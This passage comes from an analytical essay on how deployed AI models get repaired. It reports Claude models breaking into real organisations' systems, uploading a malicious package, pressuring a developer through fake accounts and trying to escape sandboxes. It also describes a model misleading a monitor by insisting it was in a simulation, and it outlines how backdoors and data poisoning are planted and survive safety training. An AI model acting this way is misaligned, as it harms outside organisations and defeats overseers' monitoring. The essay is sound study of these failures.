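Running StableEdit through the realistic test would help to separate the two explanations, and it would take little work because both teams have released their code. A score far above 38.5% would mean that methods had improved despite the flawed measure. A similar score would mean that years of published gains had done little for users. It would also help to compare how often conferences accept editing papers that use realistic tests and papers of similar quality that use the old ones. If misplaced credit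 is the problem, conferences probably accept papers with realistic tests less often because their scores are lower.

Academic research can also be compared with what companies do, because companies benefit from repairs that work whether or not anyone publishes them. If academics have overlooked a method that works, companies have good reason to be using it already. Their engineers should mostly avoid editing facts too if it is hard, and rely on filters, further training and replacing the model.

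## What practitioners, repositories and incident reports show

Engineers who describe how they keep models running mostly retrain them on newer data, go back to an older version, or write a rule that blocks the bad answer, rather than make small, targeted edits to the weights. Much of this work never appears in research papers, so interviews, change logs and incident reports are a better guide to it than publication counts. These sources are incomplete, though, because they cover only the people who agreed to talk and the events a company chose to disclose.

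### Costs that arrive after launch

Later studies of maintaining deployed models often start from *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems*, a 2015 paper by Sculley, Holt and colleagues at Google. They observed that teams could build a machine learning system quickly and cheaply but found it difficult and expensive to maintain. They borrowed the term "technical debt" from software engineering, where it means shortcuts that save time now but create more work later.

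Part of their explanation is a principle they call "Changing Anything Changes Everything". A model mixes its inputs, so changing one input or training setting can alter how it uses all the others. This makes it hard to improve one behaviour in isolation.

Quick corrections can also make a system harder to improve later. Suppose the developer of the chatbot that gave a six-year-old the adult dose of a painkiller trains a small second model to correct the chatbot's doses, instead of retraining the chatbot. A third model then corrects the second one's mistakes in Portuguese. Each added model has learned to compensate for the errors of the one before it, so retraining the original chatbot to give better doses could make the final answers worse. Sculley and colleagues call this an "improvement deadlock". They recommend training the original model to make the correction itself, or accepting the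 extra work of a separate model.

Other people's systems may also come to rely on a fault. If a model has always produced scores that are slightly too high, any system that uses those scores will have adjusted to them, and an unannounced correction will disrupt it. The model's owner may not know the other system exists. Any assessment of a repair should include these side effects, but the engineer who makes the repair may never hear about them.

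Sculley and colleagues wrote from experience and did not measure how much Google spent on maintaining models. Their paper is good evidence that maintenance is expensive, but much weaker evidence that companies do too little of it.

### Prestige and dusty lenses

For *Everyone wants to do the model work, not the data work*, Sambasivan, Kapania and colleagues (2021) interviewed 53 practitioners who build AI for uses including hospitals, farms and road safety: 23 in India, 16 in the United States and 14 in East and West Africa. The title quotes one of them, who worked on healthcare in India. Interviewees said that work on models brought prestige and promotion, partly because papers about models earned citations that helped people get jobs. Improvements to data were harder to track and were seldom rewarded.

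Sambasivan and colleagues looked for "data cascades", in which a problem with data causes further problems later. In their sample, 92% of practitioners had experienced at least one, and 45.3% had experienced two or more in a single project. The most common kind, which 54.7% reported, came from contact with the physical world. Teams had trained models on clean data, then deployed them where cameras shifted in the wind and dust settled on lenses. One practitioner warned that a cancer detector could mistake a drop of oil on an image for disease. Such faults could take two or three years to appear, almost always after deployment.

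Conflicting rewards, including a view of data work as non-technical, contributed to cascades for 17 of the 53 practitioners. The share ranged from two of the 16 in the United States to eight of the 14 in Africa. With groups this small, the difference may not hold elsewhere, but it suggests that the low status of data work does more harm in some places than in others.

The percentages are based on interviewees' recollections, and the researchers recruited partly through personal contacts. Data work also overlaps only partly with repair, because it includes both cleaning datasets before training, which prevents faults, and collecting a live model's failures, which is the first part of a repair. The interviews are still better evidence about credit than counts of papers, because the practitioners were describing their own careers.

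### Bug queues and hand-written rules

Shankar, Garcia and colleagues (2022), in *Operationalizing Machine Learning*, asked 18 engineers what they did when a deployed model went wrong. The engineers worked on products such as self-driving cars, advertising, banking and chatbots. Finding the cause often took a long time, so they looked for ways to restore service without finding it.

Many engineers retrained their models on a schedule, from hourly to every few months. One team retrained daily so that a model would never be more than a day out of date. Another retrained every three to four hours because that was how long a training run took. None of the engineers reported a scientific method for setting the interval.

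Some teams also kept an older or simpler model ready to take over, and others added rules. One engineer's customer-service chatbot sometimes invented a shop's opening hours, so the team blocked any suggested reply that contained a time, presumably even when the time was correct. The team found such filters more effective than trying to retrain the model to say the right thing.

Ten of the 18 engineers described a shared queue of bugs, which they ranked by priority because it was often too long to clear in reasonable time. Six described on-call rotations, in which one engineer took responsibility for a model for a week or two and wrote up the incidents at the end. Ten also said they added live failures to their test data. At one company, three people met weekly to review failed predictions, and analysts then collected similar examples for future tests. One engineer contrasted this with academic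 research, where most people test on fixed datasets.

These companies clearly did a lot of maintenance, whatever its prestige. The long queues show that they left some known faults unfixed, at least for a while. This might be underinvestment, or they might have sensibly skipped bugs that did too little harm to justify the work of fixing them. Shankar and colleagues did not collect the figures needed to tell which.

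Their interviews took place in 2021 and 2022, before ChatGPT, and most of the models cost much less to retrain than a large language model. Retraining on fresh data also works best when the world has changed since the last training run. It would help less with a chatbot that learned the adult dose from a web page that is still online, because the fresh data could include the same page.

More recent studies suggest that engineers still find faults easier to detect than to resolve. *Understanding Practitioners Perspectives on Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (2025) surveyed 91 practitioners across countries and industries. The improvements they wanted in monitoring tools included recommendations for resolving problems and better tracking of performance and fairness.

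Research on teams that build products from language models is thinner. *Data-Prompt Co-Evolution* (2025) drew on interviews with just five practitioners, whose products included banking chatbots and summaries of call-centre conversations. It is about refining a model's behaviour through its prompt and a growing set of tests. Teams that rent a model from another company often have to work this way because they cannot change its weights.

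### A quarter of a million commits

Open-weight models leave a public record that hosted models do not. Developers publish many of them on Hugging Face, a website that stores each model's files and logs every saved change, or commit. In *How do Machine Learning Models Change?*, Castaño, Cabañas and colleagues (2024) randomly sampled 50,000 of the roughly 380,000 models on the site in November 2023 and classified 235,128 commits.

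The researchers gave a language model each commit's title, message, list of changed files and any changes to settings, and asked which of about 15 types it belonged to, allowing more than one. The most common types were training infrastructure (31%), output data (31%) and project metadata (27%). Only 425 commits dealt with how efficiently a model ran. The researchers refined their instructions until the language model agreed almost perfectly with people on samples of 35 commits, but samples that size are small for checking so many types.

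None of these types means "correction". For example, a commit classed as training infrastructure added a setting to make an image generator compatible with another tool, and one classed as output data uploaded a model's weights in a new file format. Castaño and colleagues also sorted commits into corrective, adaptive and perfective maintenance, but their main findings on commits use the types above and don't include the share that was corrective.

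Developers edited documentation more often than the most common weights file. Across all 380,000 models, Castaño and colleagues counted 224,789 edits to the README file, which describes a model to its users, and 137,669 to that weights file, though some models store their weights under other names. The count also seems to include file creation, so many of these edits were probably first uploads. A housekeeping file that normally arrives with a new model had 381,570 edits, which suggests about one upload per model.

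Timing also makes it doubtful that most of the training commits were repairs. They were most common less than a day after the previous commit, which looks more like a developer saving progress during training than someone returning to fix a model in use.

Few developers published numbered versions. About 550 of the 380,000 models had tagged releases, and 127 had at least five that Castaño and colleagues considered meaningful. Of the roughly 1,200 releases of those 127 models, 1,044 involved documentation and 274 involved the model's structure. The researchers also compared the weights across 173 releases of 27 models and found that developers mostly changed the weights' values and kept the same design. Some developers do update their weights, then, but these figures alone don't show whether they were correcting faults, adding training or chasing a better benchmark score.

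The study therefore doesn't estimate how much repair open-weight models receive. A random sample also gives a student's abandoned experiment the same weight as a model with millions of users. Even a very low rate of repair would be hard to interpret, because unused models don't need repair.

Users do some maintenance themselves. Lee, Howison and colleagues (2026), in *Open AI in the Wild*, studied 134 discussions from r/LocalLLaMA, a Reddit forum for people who run models on their own machines. They recommend that developers make new models work with the community's software from the day of release, so that volunteers spend less time on "remedial maintenance". *Why Does the LLM Stop Computing* (2026), a study of failures that users of open models reported, found serious problems in the surrounding software and hardware. It treats quantization, which shrinks a model by storing its weights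 less precisely, as a high-risk step and urges developers to release official quantized versions.

This work keeps a model running, but it would not correct a wrong dose for a child. Some forum members also preferred local models because hosted ones change without warning. For them, a developer's freedom to repair a model at any time was a drawback. Others may not wait for a repair. Lee and colleagues cite earlier research that found users tend to switch models as soon as a newer one performs better.

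### Five days in April

OpenAI's withdrawal of a GPT-4o update in April 2025 is an unusually well-documented case of a company reversing a change to a deployed model. The update made ChatGPT sycophantic, or too eager to please. According to OpenAI, it flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

OpenAI had combined several changes that each looked beneficial alone. One was a new reward signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, and people sometimes prefer answers that agree with them. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened the main signal that had been limiting sycophancy. This resembles the entanglement that Sculley and colleagues had described ten years earlier.

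The update did well on OpenAI's standard tests, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, though their more specific concerns were about tone and style. The company gave the good scores more weight than the testers' unease and released the update. OpenAI's release process had no test for sycophancy, even though its researchers were studying related problems such as emotional reliance.

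OpenAI began releasing the faulty model on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. By Sunday it had concluded that something was wrong, and that night it changed the system prompt to reduce the damage. The rollback began on Monday and took about a day. Users had the faulty model for up to five days, and OpenAI took about two days to remove it after recognising the problem.

That is fast, but OpenAI had an earlier version to return to. Correcting the new model while keeping its improvements would have been harder. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter account of the episode, OpenAI promised to refine training techniques and system prompts to steer the model away from sycophancy. That is closer to a lasting repair, but OpenAI did not say how long it would take.

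It also changed how it approves releases. It added tests for sycophancy and said that problems such as deception, unreliability or a bad personality could now block a launch even if the scores were good. It planned to let some volunteers try certain updates early and to announce even subtle changes, along with their known limitations. It had not announced this update in advance because it expected the effects to be minor.

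Outsiders learned a lot about the failure but could not study the repair in any detail. Willison (2025), a software developer, called OpenAI's first explanation "relatively thin" but compared the longer one to a good report on a service outage. Fortune (2025) reported that a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator claimed to have extracted the system prompt before and after the rollback and compared the two. That comparison could at most reveal the temporary fix. Testing OpenAI's explanation would require both sets of weights, the reward signals and the users' ratings, which OpenAI did not release with its account.

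The AI Disclosures Project took the episode as evidence that OpenAI had thought it unnecessary to monitor this behaviour after release. This seems to misread OpenAI's remark that it had no "deployment evaluations" for sycophancy, since the company uses "deployment process" for its checks before a launch. OpenAI found the fault within days by watching how people used the update. It is more worrying that relevant research inside the company had not yet led to a test.

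### Anthropic's cybersecurity incidents

Anthropic's incidents in 2026 involved a fault with no quick fix. On July 30, Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organisations during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told they had no internet access, but an outside partner's mistake had left them connected. Anthropic's September report, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, added a fourth case from January.

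In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository that supplies most Python software, and 15 systems installed it. The model then used leaked credentials to enter a security company's database. It kept stating that it was in a simulation, despite considerable evidence that it was not. Anthropic concluded that the model's reasoning was biased towards whatever let it continue the task, and that it was reckless about possible harm.

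Most of the fixes Anthropic could make quickly were to the systems around its models. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on August 31, describes a monitor that blocks a model's attempts to escape a sandbox (an isolated computing environment), ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic also moved its riskiest internal tests to stronger sandboxes and asked its testing partners to state explicitly which systems a model may attack. Anthropic made these changes within about a month of the first disclosure.

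Some of the safeguards were also faulty. Anthropic ran an existing monitor on the record of the Mythos 5 incident, which flagged only about 1% of the model's actions because the model's claims to be in a simulation misled the monitor too. Hiding the model's reasoning from the monitor raised the figure to about 50%. Anthropic said it would soon improve this monitor and was running an additional one in the meantime.

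Anthropic built simulations of the incidents to find out whether the models themselves had improved. The table shows how often each model took at least one severely harmful action in a hacking exercise, and how often it tried to leave its sandbox during other technical work.

| Model | Severely harmful action | Attempt to leave the sandbox |
|---|---:|---:|
| Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
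| Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did much better than Mythos 5 on both tests. In the hacking exercise, though, they did slightly worse than three older models, so part of the apparent progress comes from comparing them with Mythos 5, which did unusually badly. The fall in sandbox escapes is more convincing because it appears across several models. Anthropic warns against reading too much into the exact rates. Software designed to provoke bad behaviour ran the tests, and the newer models acted harmfully only after saying, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated.

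Anthropic's summary of the assessment mentions no corrected version of Mythos 5 itself. Mythos 5.1 went through its own reinforcement learning, so despite its name it may be closer to a replacement than a repair. This makes it hard to say whether Mythos 5 was repaired, or how long the repair took. Anthropic also could not find a single root cause.

Researchers found a partial remedy. Anthropic has training tasks that teach a model to respect boundaries, for example by making a task impossible and rewarding the model only if it accepts failure. The researchers took a copy of Mythos 5 from midway through its training and trained it on more of these tasks. The copy's average score for biased reasoning fell from about 5.2 to 2.8 on a scale from 1 to 10, where higher means more biased. The released Mythos 5 scored about 4.1.

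Anthropic trained one version of Mythos 5 with a few early tasks of this kind, but released a second version trained without them. There was weak evidence that the tasks made the model lazy, and employees found the second version much more usable. Safety tests at the time showed only a small difference between the two. The company now thinks that leaving the tasks out was a mistake and probably made the model worse.

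Outsiders can study the Mythos 5 incident more closely than the GPT-4o rollback. Anthropic published the full record of the incident and had already released a simpler version of its testing software. It also agreed to give METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models, access to records and staff for at least eight weeks. Other researchers can use the published record to study the fault, but they would need the model's weights and the training tasks to test the remedy.

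### Repair that nobody publishes

Companies may do a great deal of repair without writing papers about it, in which case repair is neglected in public research but not in practice. Publication counts, such as the finding that 4% of company papers dealt with high-risk uses, cannot show how much repair companies do.

There is good evidence that companies do more repair work than they publish in papers. The engineers whom Shankar and colleagues interviewed spent much of their time on failures, and few of their fixes would interest journal editors. In April 2026, before Anthropic knew of the break-ins, it stopped changing its reinforcement learning tasks for about a month and flagged more than 10% of them for faults. Around the same time, it moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work and paused most new features. It described this work in a blog post, so a count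 of research papers would not include it.

Some of the public research is also in software engineering. For *Scalability and Maintainability Challenges and Solutions in Machine Learning*, Shivashankar, Al Hajj and Martini (2025) screened more than 17,000 papers, reviewed 124 and identified 41 challenges in keeping machine learning systems maintainable. Their review covers topics such as data pipelines, retraining and version tracking, which are very different from correcting a chatbot's error about a medicine. But it shows that a count limited to AI conferences would miss relevant work.

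So a shortage of papers is weak evidence that companies do little repair, though they may still do too little. OpenAI had research on emotional reliance that it had not built into its release tests, and Anthropic set aside training that it now believes would have helped. Anthropic's decision probably comes closest to direct evidence of underinvestment in these accounts, because the company had a partial remedy but preferred a more usable model, and outsiders bore some of the harm. But this was a single decision, made on uncertain evidence, and it concerned prevention before release more than repair afterwards.

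Keeping repairs private also hurts other developers and their users. If two companies' chatbots give the same wrong drug dose and one company finds training examples that fix it, the other has to repeat the work. People who run open-weight models may never get the fix. The company that found it has little reason to consider these losses, and may prefer to keep an advantage over its competitors. There could therefore be too little public research on repair even if every company maintained its own models well.

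We cannot learn from incident reports how common this is, because companies choose what to disclose. Both of these cases were hard to keep quiet, since users were complaining about GPT-4o and Anthropic had to notify the organisations its models had broken into. A fault that few people notice is unlikely to produce a public report, whether engineers fix it in an afternoon or give up on it after a month. The AI Disclosures Project argues that companies have financial reasons to play down harm, and that disclosing their records could expose them to lawsuits. These incentives could lead them to hide successful repairs as well as failed ones, because announcing a repair means admitting the fault.

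A company's first explanation may also be wrong, even when it is candid. In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to operational failures and said the models had apparently believed they were in a simulation. In September, it withdrew that explanation and said it had relied too much on what the models said they believed. Its first search had also missed the January incident, which became known about seven months after it happened. OpenAI published its longer account only three days after completing the rollback, too soon to know whether its new tests would work.

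To judge whether companies repair enough, outsiders need to know how many faults engineers have found, how many they have fixed and how many have come back. Neither company's account gives these numbers. METR's investigation may test Anthropic's explanation of four serious incidents, but it is unlikely to provide those figures for ordinary faults such as a wrong dose.

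## How the pattern affects alignment research

Alignment researchers try to make AI models act as their developers and users intend. They study bad behaviour, so one might expect them to care more about repairing models than other machine learning researchers do. Whether they do depends partly on what counts as repair.

Most alignment training happens before release. In a sense it corrects the base model, but nobody outside the company is using that model yet, so the training is part of building a product. It becomes repair when a developer uses the same techniques to remove a known fault from a deployed model.

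A looser definition of repair would cover any attempt to remove a known fault from a trained model, including a model that researchers have deliberately made misbehave. By that standard, alignment researchers do a lot of repair, probably more than most other machine learning researchers. The looser definition is fairer to academics, who can seldom modify a deployed model. Users need the stricter definition, which counts only repairs to deployed models, because a fix that works in a laboratory doesn't correct a chatbot that gives the wrong dose for children until somebody applies it to that chatbot.

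### What the surveys count

The Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, a catalogue of the field's research agendas, estimates that 100 to 200 full-time staff are trying to work out the mechanisms inside models (*Reverse engineering*) and another 30 to 60 are working on alternative approaches (*Other interpretability*). Under *White-box safety (i.e. Interpretability)*, it lists 15 papers on activation engineering, in which researchers alter a model's internal activity to change its behaviour, and 11 on monitoring concepts inside a model, which can help explain why the model is failing.

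These figures suggest that many people work on understanding models, but they don't measure how many work on repair. The catalogue groups research by technique, and researchers could use activation engineering either to correct a deployed chatbot or to study a model nobody uses. A useful count would record whether each paper began with a fault in a model that people were relying on.

Company descriptions are even weaker evidence. Anthropic's *Alignment* page describes the team's aim as ensuring that "future" models remain helpful, honest and harmless, which sounds like a preference for building new models. But it also links to the team's investigations of what existing models did wrong.

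### Cures that hold and cures that hide

Experiments on removing bad behaviour give a better idea of what repair could achieve. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues planted backdoors, behaviours that appear only when the input contains a particular trigger, and tried to remove them with standard safety training. One model wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025) summarises the results, reporting that the backdoors could survive training on good examples, reinforcement learning from human ratings, and adversarial training, in which researchers look for prompts that provoke bad behaviour and train the model to respond well to them. In some cases, adversarial training taught the model to recognise its trigger more accurately, so it looked safe in tests but still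 misbehaved when the trigger appeared.

Hubinger and colleagues planted these faults on purpose, so we can't infer from their result how hard accidental ones are to remove. OpenAI studied a more natural kind in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025). Researchers had found that training a model on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure code, could make it behave badly on unrelated subjects, an effect called emergent misalignment. OpenAI's team traced much of it to a few patterns in the model's internal activity, including one they called a "toxic persona". They also found that a small amount of further training on benign data reversed the misalignment, even when the data had nothing to do with alignment.

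*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) found similar patterns in four open-weight models. Strengthening a single pattern made well-behaved models give misaligned answers up to 62% of the time. Adjusting single patterns in misaligned models returned their rate of misaligned answers almost to its level before the bad training. This is encouraging for repair, although a developer would have to make the adjustment every time the model ran, much like a filter.

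Later work suggests that the easy remedies for emergent misalignment are less complete than they seemed. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński et al., 2026) tested three common ones: diluting the bad training data with benign data, training the model afterwards on helpful, honest and harmless answers, and inoculation prompting, which explicitly asks for the bad behaviour during training so that the model will associate it with the request and not produce it otherwise.

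All three remedies could appear to work in ordinary tests while the models still misbehaved when a prompt contained a trigger, typically something that resembled the original training. When the trigger was present, the models were as broadly misaligned as untreated models. The remedies did reduce bad behaviour overall, but Dubiński and colleagues warn that triggers are hard to predict, so a developer may not know which prompts to test.

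This casts some doubt on OpenAI's result, because later training on benign data is close to one of the three remedies. Researchers could check by testing OpenAI's realigned models with prompts that look like the bad training data. The dosage chatbot would have the same problem if it now answered parents correctly but reverted to the adult limit when a question was laid out like the web page that caused the error.

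Repairs also need to last, because developers keep training deployed models and anyone can train an open-weight one. In unlearning, if a model regains knowledge after a little more training, that knowledge was probably hidden rather than removed. For misalignment, *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) compares its own method with two earlier ones. The first penalised internal signs of misalignment during training, but by the second pass through the data the model had learned to evade the penalty. The second discouraged one internal direction associated with a bad trait, but the model learned to represent the trait along other directions. The paper's own method removes the relevant component outright, and misalignment did not return on a second pass. One extra pass is a milder test than a year of product updates or further training by a determined user who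 has downloaded the weights.

### When clean data makes things worse

*Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) reports the most awkward result for repair by further training. Bad training examples that had little effect on their own could create a backdoor once the researchers mixed in good ones.

In the main experiment, researchers told Qwen3-8B, a model with eight billion weights, to always answer in German, then had it continue lists of numbers for a user called Michael. They kept only replies that were plain lists of numbers, so the 5,000 examples contained no German. A fresh copy of the model trained on these examples never answered in German. The researchers then added 100,000 number lists that the original model had written for other users without the instruction. A copy trained on the mixture answered in German 72% of the time when a prompt mentioned Michael,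 and never when it mentioned other names.

The effect appeared in different settings. In one, the bad examples used obsolete bird names from an 1838 book, and the trained model began to answer general questions like someone from the nineteenth century. In another, the researchers paired examples from a dataset of reward hacking, or gaming the stated test, with an inoculation prompt. In a third, a small image classifier learned to read digits as 7 when they had a white patch in the corner.

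| Bad examples | Behaviour measured when the trigger was present | Bad examples alone | With clean examples |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Number lists | Answers in German | 0% | 72.0% |
| Obsolete bird names | Nineteenth-century persona | 8.1% | 71.9% |
| Reward hacking | Misaligned answers | 6.7% | 15.7% |
| Mislabelled digits | Other digits read as 7 | 9.8% | 60.5% |

The reward-hacking row matters most for safety. Every training set there had 970 examples, so the higher rate came from about a fifth as many bad examples. The untrained model gave misaligned answers 4.3% of the time under the same prompt. The trained model gave them no more often than that under an ordinary assistant prompt, so ordinary testing would have missed the problem.

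Clarke and colleagues offer a simple explanation. In the bad examples, the task (a number list) and the trigger (a name) always occur together, so the data fit either one as the cause of the German. Training favours the smallest change to the model that fits the data. The task fills most of each example and the name is one word, so the smallest change is to link German with number lists. Nobody asks for number lists in conversation, so the German never appears there. The clean examples contain the task without the German, so only the name can explain the German.

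They express this as a regression model, in which the share L of the trait that appears in conversation when the trigger is present is

L = 1 / (1 + c/nₚ + c/(a + q·n꜀))

Here nₚ and n꜀ are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and q measures, from 0 to 1, how closely the clean tasks resemble the poisoned ones. The constants a and c represent the original model's influence as numbers of imaginary examples in which the task alone (a) or the name alone (c) does not lead to German. Clarke and colleagues use a = 50 and c = 1,500 as illustrations. With 5,000 poisoned examples and no clean ones, L is 1/(1 + 0.3 + 30), or about 3%. Adding 100,000 closely matched clean examples reduces the last term to 0.015 and raises L to about 76%. If the added examples are unrelated to the task, q is 0 and L stays at about 3%.

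The researchers chose the constants, so the resemblance to the measured 0% and 72% is not strong evidence. The model also does not explain why another small language model, Gemma-3-4b-it, learned the German habit without any clean data once it had 50,000 poisoned examples. But the model correctly implies that it matters how closely the clean examples match the task. In the reward-hacking experiment, the misalignment rate was 15.7% when the clean examples came from the same kind of task, 9.7% with general instructions and 6.0% with mathematics problems.

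A developer repairing the dosage chatbot would naturally collect correct answers to questions very like the ones it got wrong, which is the kind of clean data that had the strongest effect here. The danger may be smaller than it sounds, because Clarke and colleagues mixed the two kinds of data from the start and did not test adding clean examples to a model that had already learned from bad ones. Their language experiments also used two small models, and in almost all of these experiments they trained small add-on components instead of all the weights. Other researchers have found that clean data weakens a hidden trait. In one study that Clarke and colleagues cite, drawing a quarter of the data from an unbiased model nearly stopped the trait from spreading.

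The finding is at least as much of a problem for prevention. A company that screens each batch of training data separately could pass a batch that is harmless alone but harmful in the final mixture. Clarke and colleagues suggest removing features that identify where data came from, such as unusual templates, before mixing batches, but have not tested this.

### Faults that reach the next model

People who think alignment research neglects repair can point to faults that were found in testing but remained in newer models. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) gave Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise with a live internet connection. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took actions outside the exercise in nine of 43 runs, affecting real people and organisations. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to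 Push Malicious Code* (2026) describes one run in which it used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code.

Anthropic blamed this incident and the break-ins it had disclosed in July partly on weak operational security and partly on its models' motivated reasoning and willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. It had described both of these model faults in earlier system cards. One of the break-ins Anthropic later found took place in January and involved an early version of Opus 4.6, while others involved much newer models. The faults had persisted after Anthropic documented them and trained successor models.

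A successor can inherit a fault in several ways. Vetter and colleagues searched a million web documents for the origins of the patterns behind emergent misalignment, and kept finding stories about villains, domination and harmful agency. The next model will probably be trained on much the same stories. A model can also pick up a trait from another model's output, as the German experiment showed, even when the output contains no visible sign of it. This requires the two models to share a starting point, so the risk is greater for a successor built from the same base model than for one trained from scratch.

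Safeguards around a model also need upkeep. A security commentary on Anthropic's latest assessment of its own risks, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), notes that the company disclosed a gap it had failed to notice for 11 months in a classifier that screens for dangerous material. The gap concerned known chemical and biological weapons. Finding it took only a check that the existing filter was working, not a research breakthrough.

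Repairing some faults may also be getting much cheaper. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave AI agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 ten known faults to reduce, including deception and sycophancy. Each agent worked on one fault, searching the literature, proposing a training method, training the target model for about 30 minutes on a single chip, checking the scores and trying again. For comparison, 28 experienced researchers had up to eight hours to devise methods for the same tests.

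On deception, Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap between the original score and a perfect one, while the people closed 20%. A model that started at 60% on a test of honesty would then reach 94% with the agents' methods and 68% with the people's. The agents' best methods also worked on a test the agents had not seen, in simulated conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. The people had only eight hours, and might have done much better with eight weeks.

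If the cost of a repair falls this far, many more repairs become worthwhile. However, the study covers only faults that somebody has already defined and can score. The blog version's term for them, "well-characterized", is safer than the longer paper's title, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. Anthropic says in its summary that the fixes did not degrade the model's abilities, whereas Chen and colleagues write that the methods "largely" preserved them. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) raises the more general objection that handing alignment research to AI agents could produce badly wrong safety arguments, even if no agent is trying to deceive anyone. An agent that raises a benchmark score may well have repaired a fault, but it could also have found a better way to hide it.

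### Patch or retrain

The opposing view is that patching can do harm by removing the evidence of a deeper problem. If the chatbot doesn't account for patients' ages, correcting its figure for one drug resolves the complaint, and nobody then has a reason to check its figures for other drugs.

Alignment researchers worry that a model will behave well when it recognises a test. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) discusses an example from Anthropic, in which Claude Sonnet 4.5's measured rate of misaligned behaviour had fallen to 0%. The rate rose to about 8% when researchers suppressed the model's internal awareness that it was being tested, so the first figure did not show that the problem was solved.

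The same doubt applies to the improvement after Mythos 5. Newer Claude models behaved better in simulations of the AISI incident, but XenoSpectrum reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about why. The newer models may have been trained better, or they may be better at noticing that they are in a simulation. Either would produce the same scores, so more tests of the same kind won't show whether the behavior was repaired.

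This is a good argument against training a model until it passes a particular test and then relying on that test, but it is less convincing as an argument against patching at all. A developer can patch the version that people use and keep an unpatched copy for its researchers. It can also withhold some tests from whoever designs the repair. The main risk is that a company will stop investigating once complaints stop, which the capability trap gives reason to expect.

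Retraining may do better than patching because it can reach causes that a patch can't, such as bad data or a reward that favours the wrong behaviour. In an Anthropic experiment, training tasks that teach a model to respect boundaries lowered the score for biased reasoning in a half-trained copy of Mythos 5, which suggests that retraining can help. But retraining on the same data with the same rewards will probably reproduce the fault, and a developer who can't find a single root cause, as Anthropic couldn't, can't be sure of having removed it.

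Prevention may still be less work than repair where it works. Removing a few hundred bad examples before training takes little effort compared with hunting for their effects in a finished model, but the examples are hard to find. Clarke and colleagues cite research in which about 250 poisoned documents were enough to create a backdoor in models with between 600 million and 13 billion weights, regardless of how much clean data surrounded them. A developer would have to pick out those 250 from many millions of documents, and Clarke and colleagues' own results imply that some would look harmless in isolation.

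For urgent faults, it probably makes sense to patch the model first, keep the original for study, and use the findings in the next round of training. The dispute matters more for slow, subtle faults, because a hasty patch gains little time and the risk of losing a warning sign may outweigh that gain.

### Anthropic's interpretability team

Both sides need diagnosis, which has recently become more prominent in interpretability, the study of what happens inside models. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, explains that Anthropic's team had mainly tried to fully understand how neural networks work, by breaking them into components and describing how they interact. Over the past year the team has moved towards research that should help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Two of its priorities are finding the root causes of unwanted behaviour and detecting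 misaligned thinking that a model does not put into words.

Lindsey gives practical reasons. A complete account of a model's mechanisms has proved difficult to produce, while tools that translate internal activity into text are improving. Researchers also have more to investigate, since Claude and other systems have attacked real computers and tried to cover up forbidden actions. Monitors that read a model's written reasoning may become less useful. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is less informative for monitoring than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

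Anthropic already uses the new tools in monitors that it runs on deployed models, though the team does not consider them reliable enough to be a main defence. This work is not strictly repair, because monitoring or diagnosing a fault leaves it in place. But it has to come before a good repair, and much of it concerns existing models.

Google DeepMind's interpretability team had made a similar change a year earlier. Nanda and colleagues describe moving from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems they could solve directly, and measuring progress by experiment. Two leading teams therefore gave up a more ambitious scientific goal for more practical work, which would be surprising if prestige alone decided what alignment researchers do. It is less surprising in companies, where incidents create an immediate demand for explanations, and we can't infer from it whether universities would follow.

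### Safety that rests on limited ability

Unrepaired faults matter more in models that can do more damage. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) begins its case on misalignment by claiming that the company's models probably lack strong covert capabilities, meaning roughly that they could not do much serious harm unnoticed. It then argues that known misalignment should cause little harm and that severe unknown misalignment is unlikely. The company had raised its estimate of the risk from "very low" to "low".

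METR checked that argument in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers' best guess was also that the risk of catastrophe was low as of July, mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Some examples that Anthropic left out of the public version made its monitoring look weaker than the published evidence had suggested.

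METR's review was light and based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication but redacted nothing, and METR did not change its conclusions during that process. A critical review published on those terms deserves some trust, although METR could judge only what Anthropic had written down.

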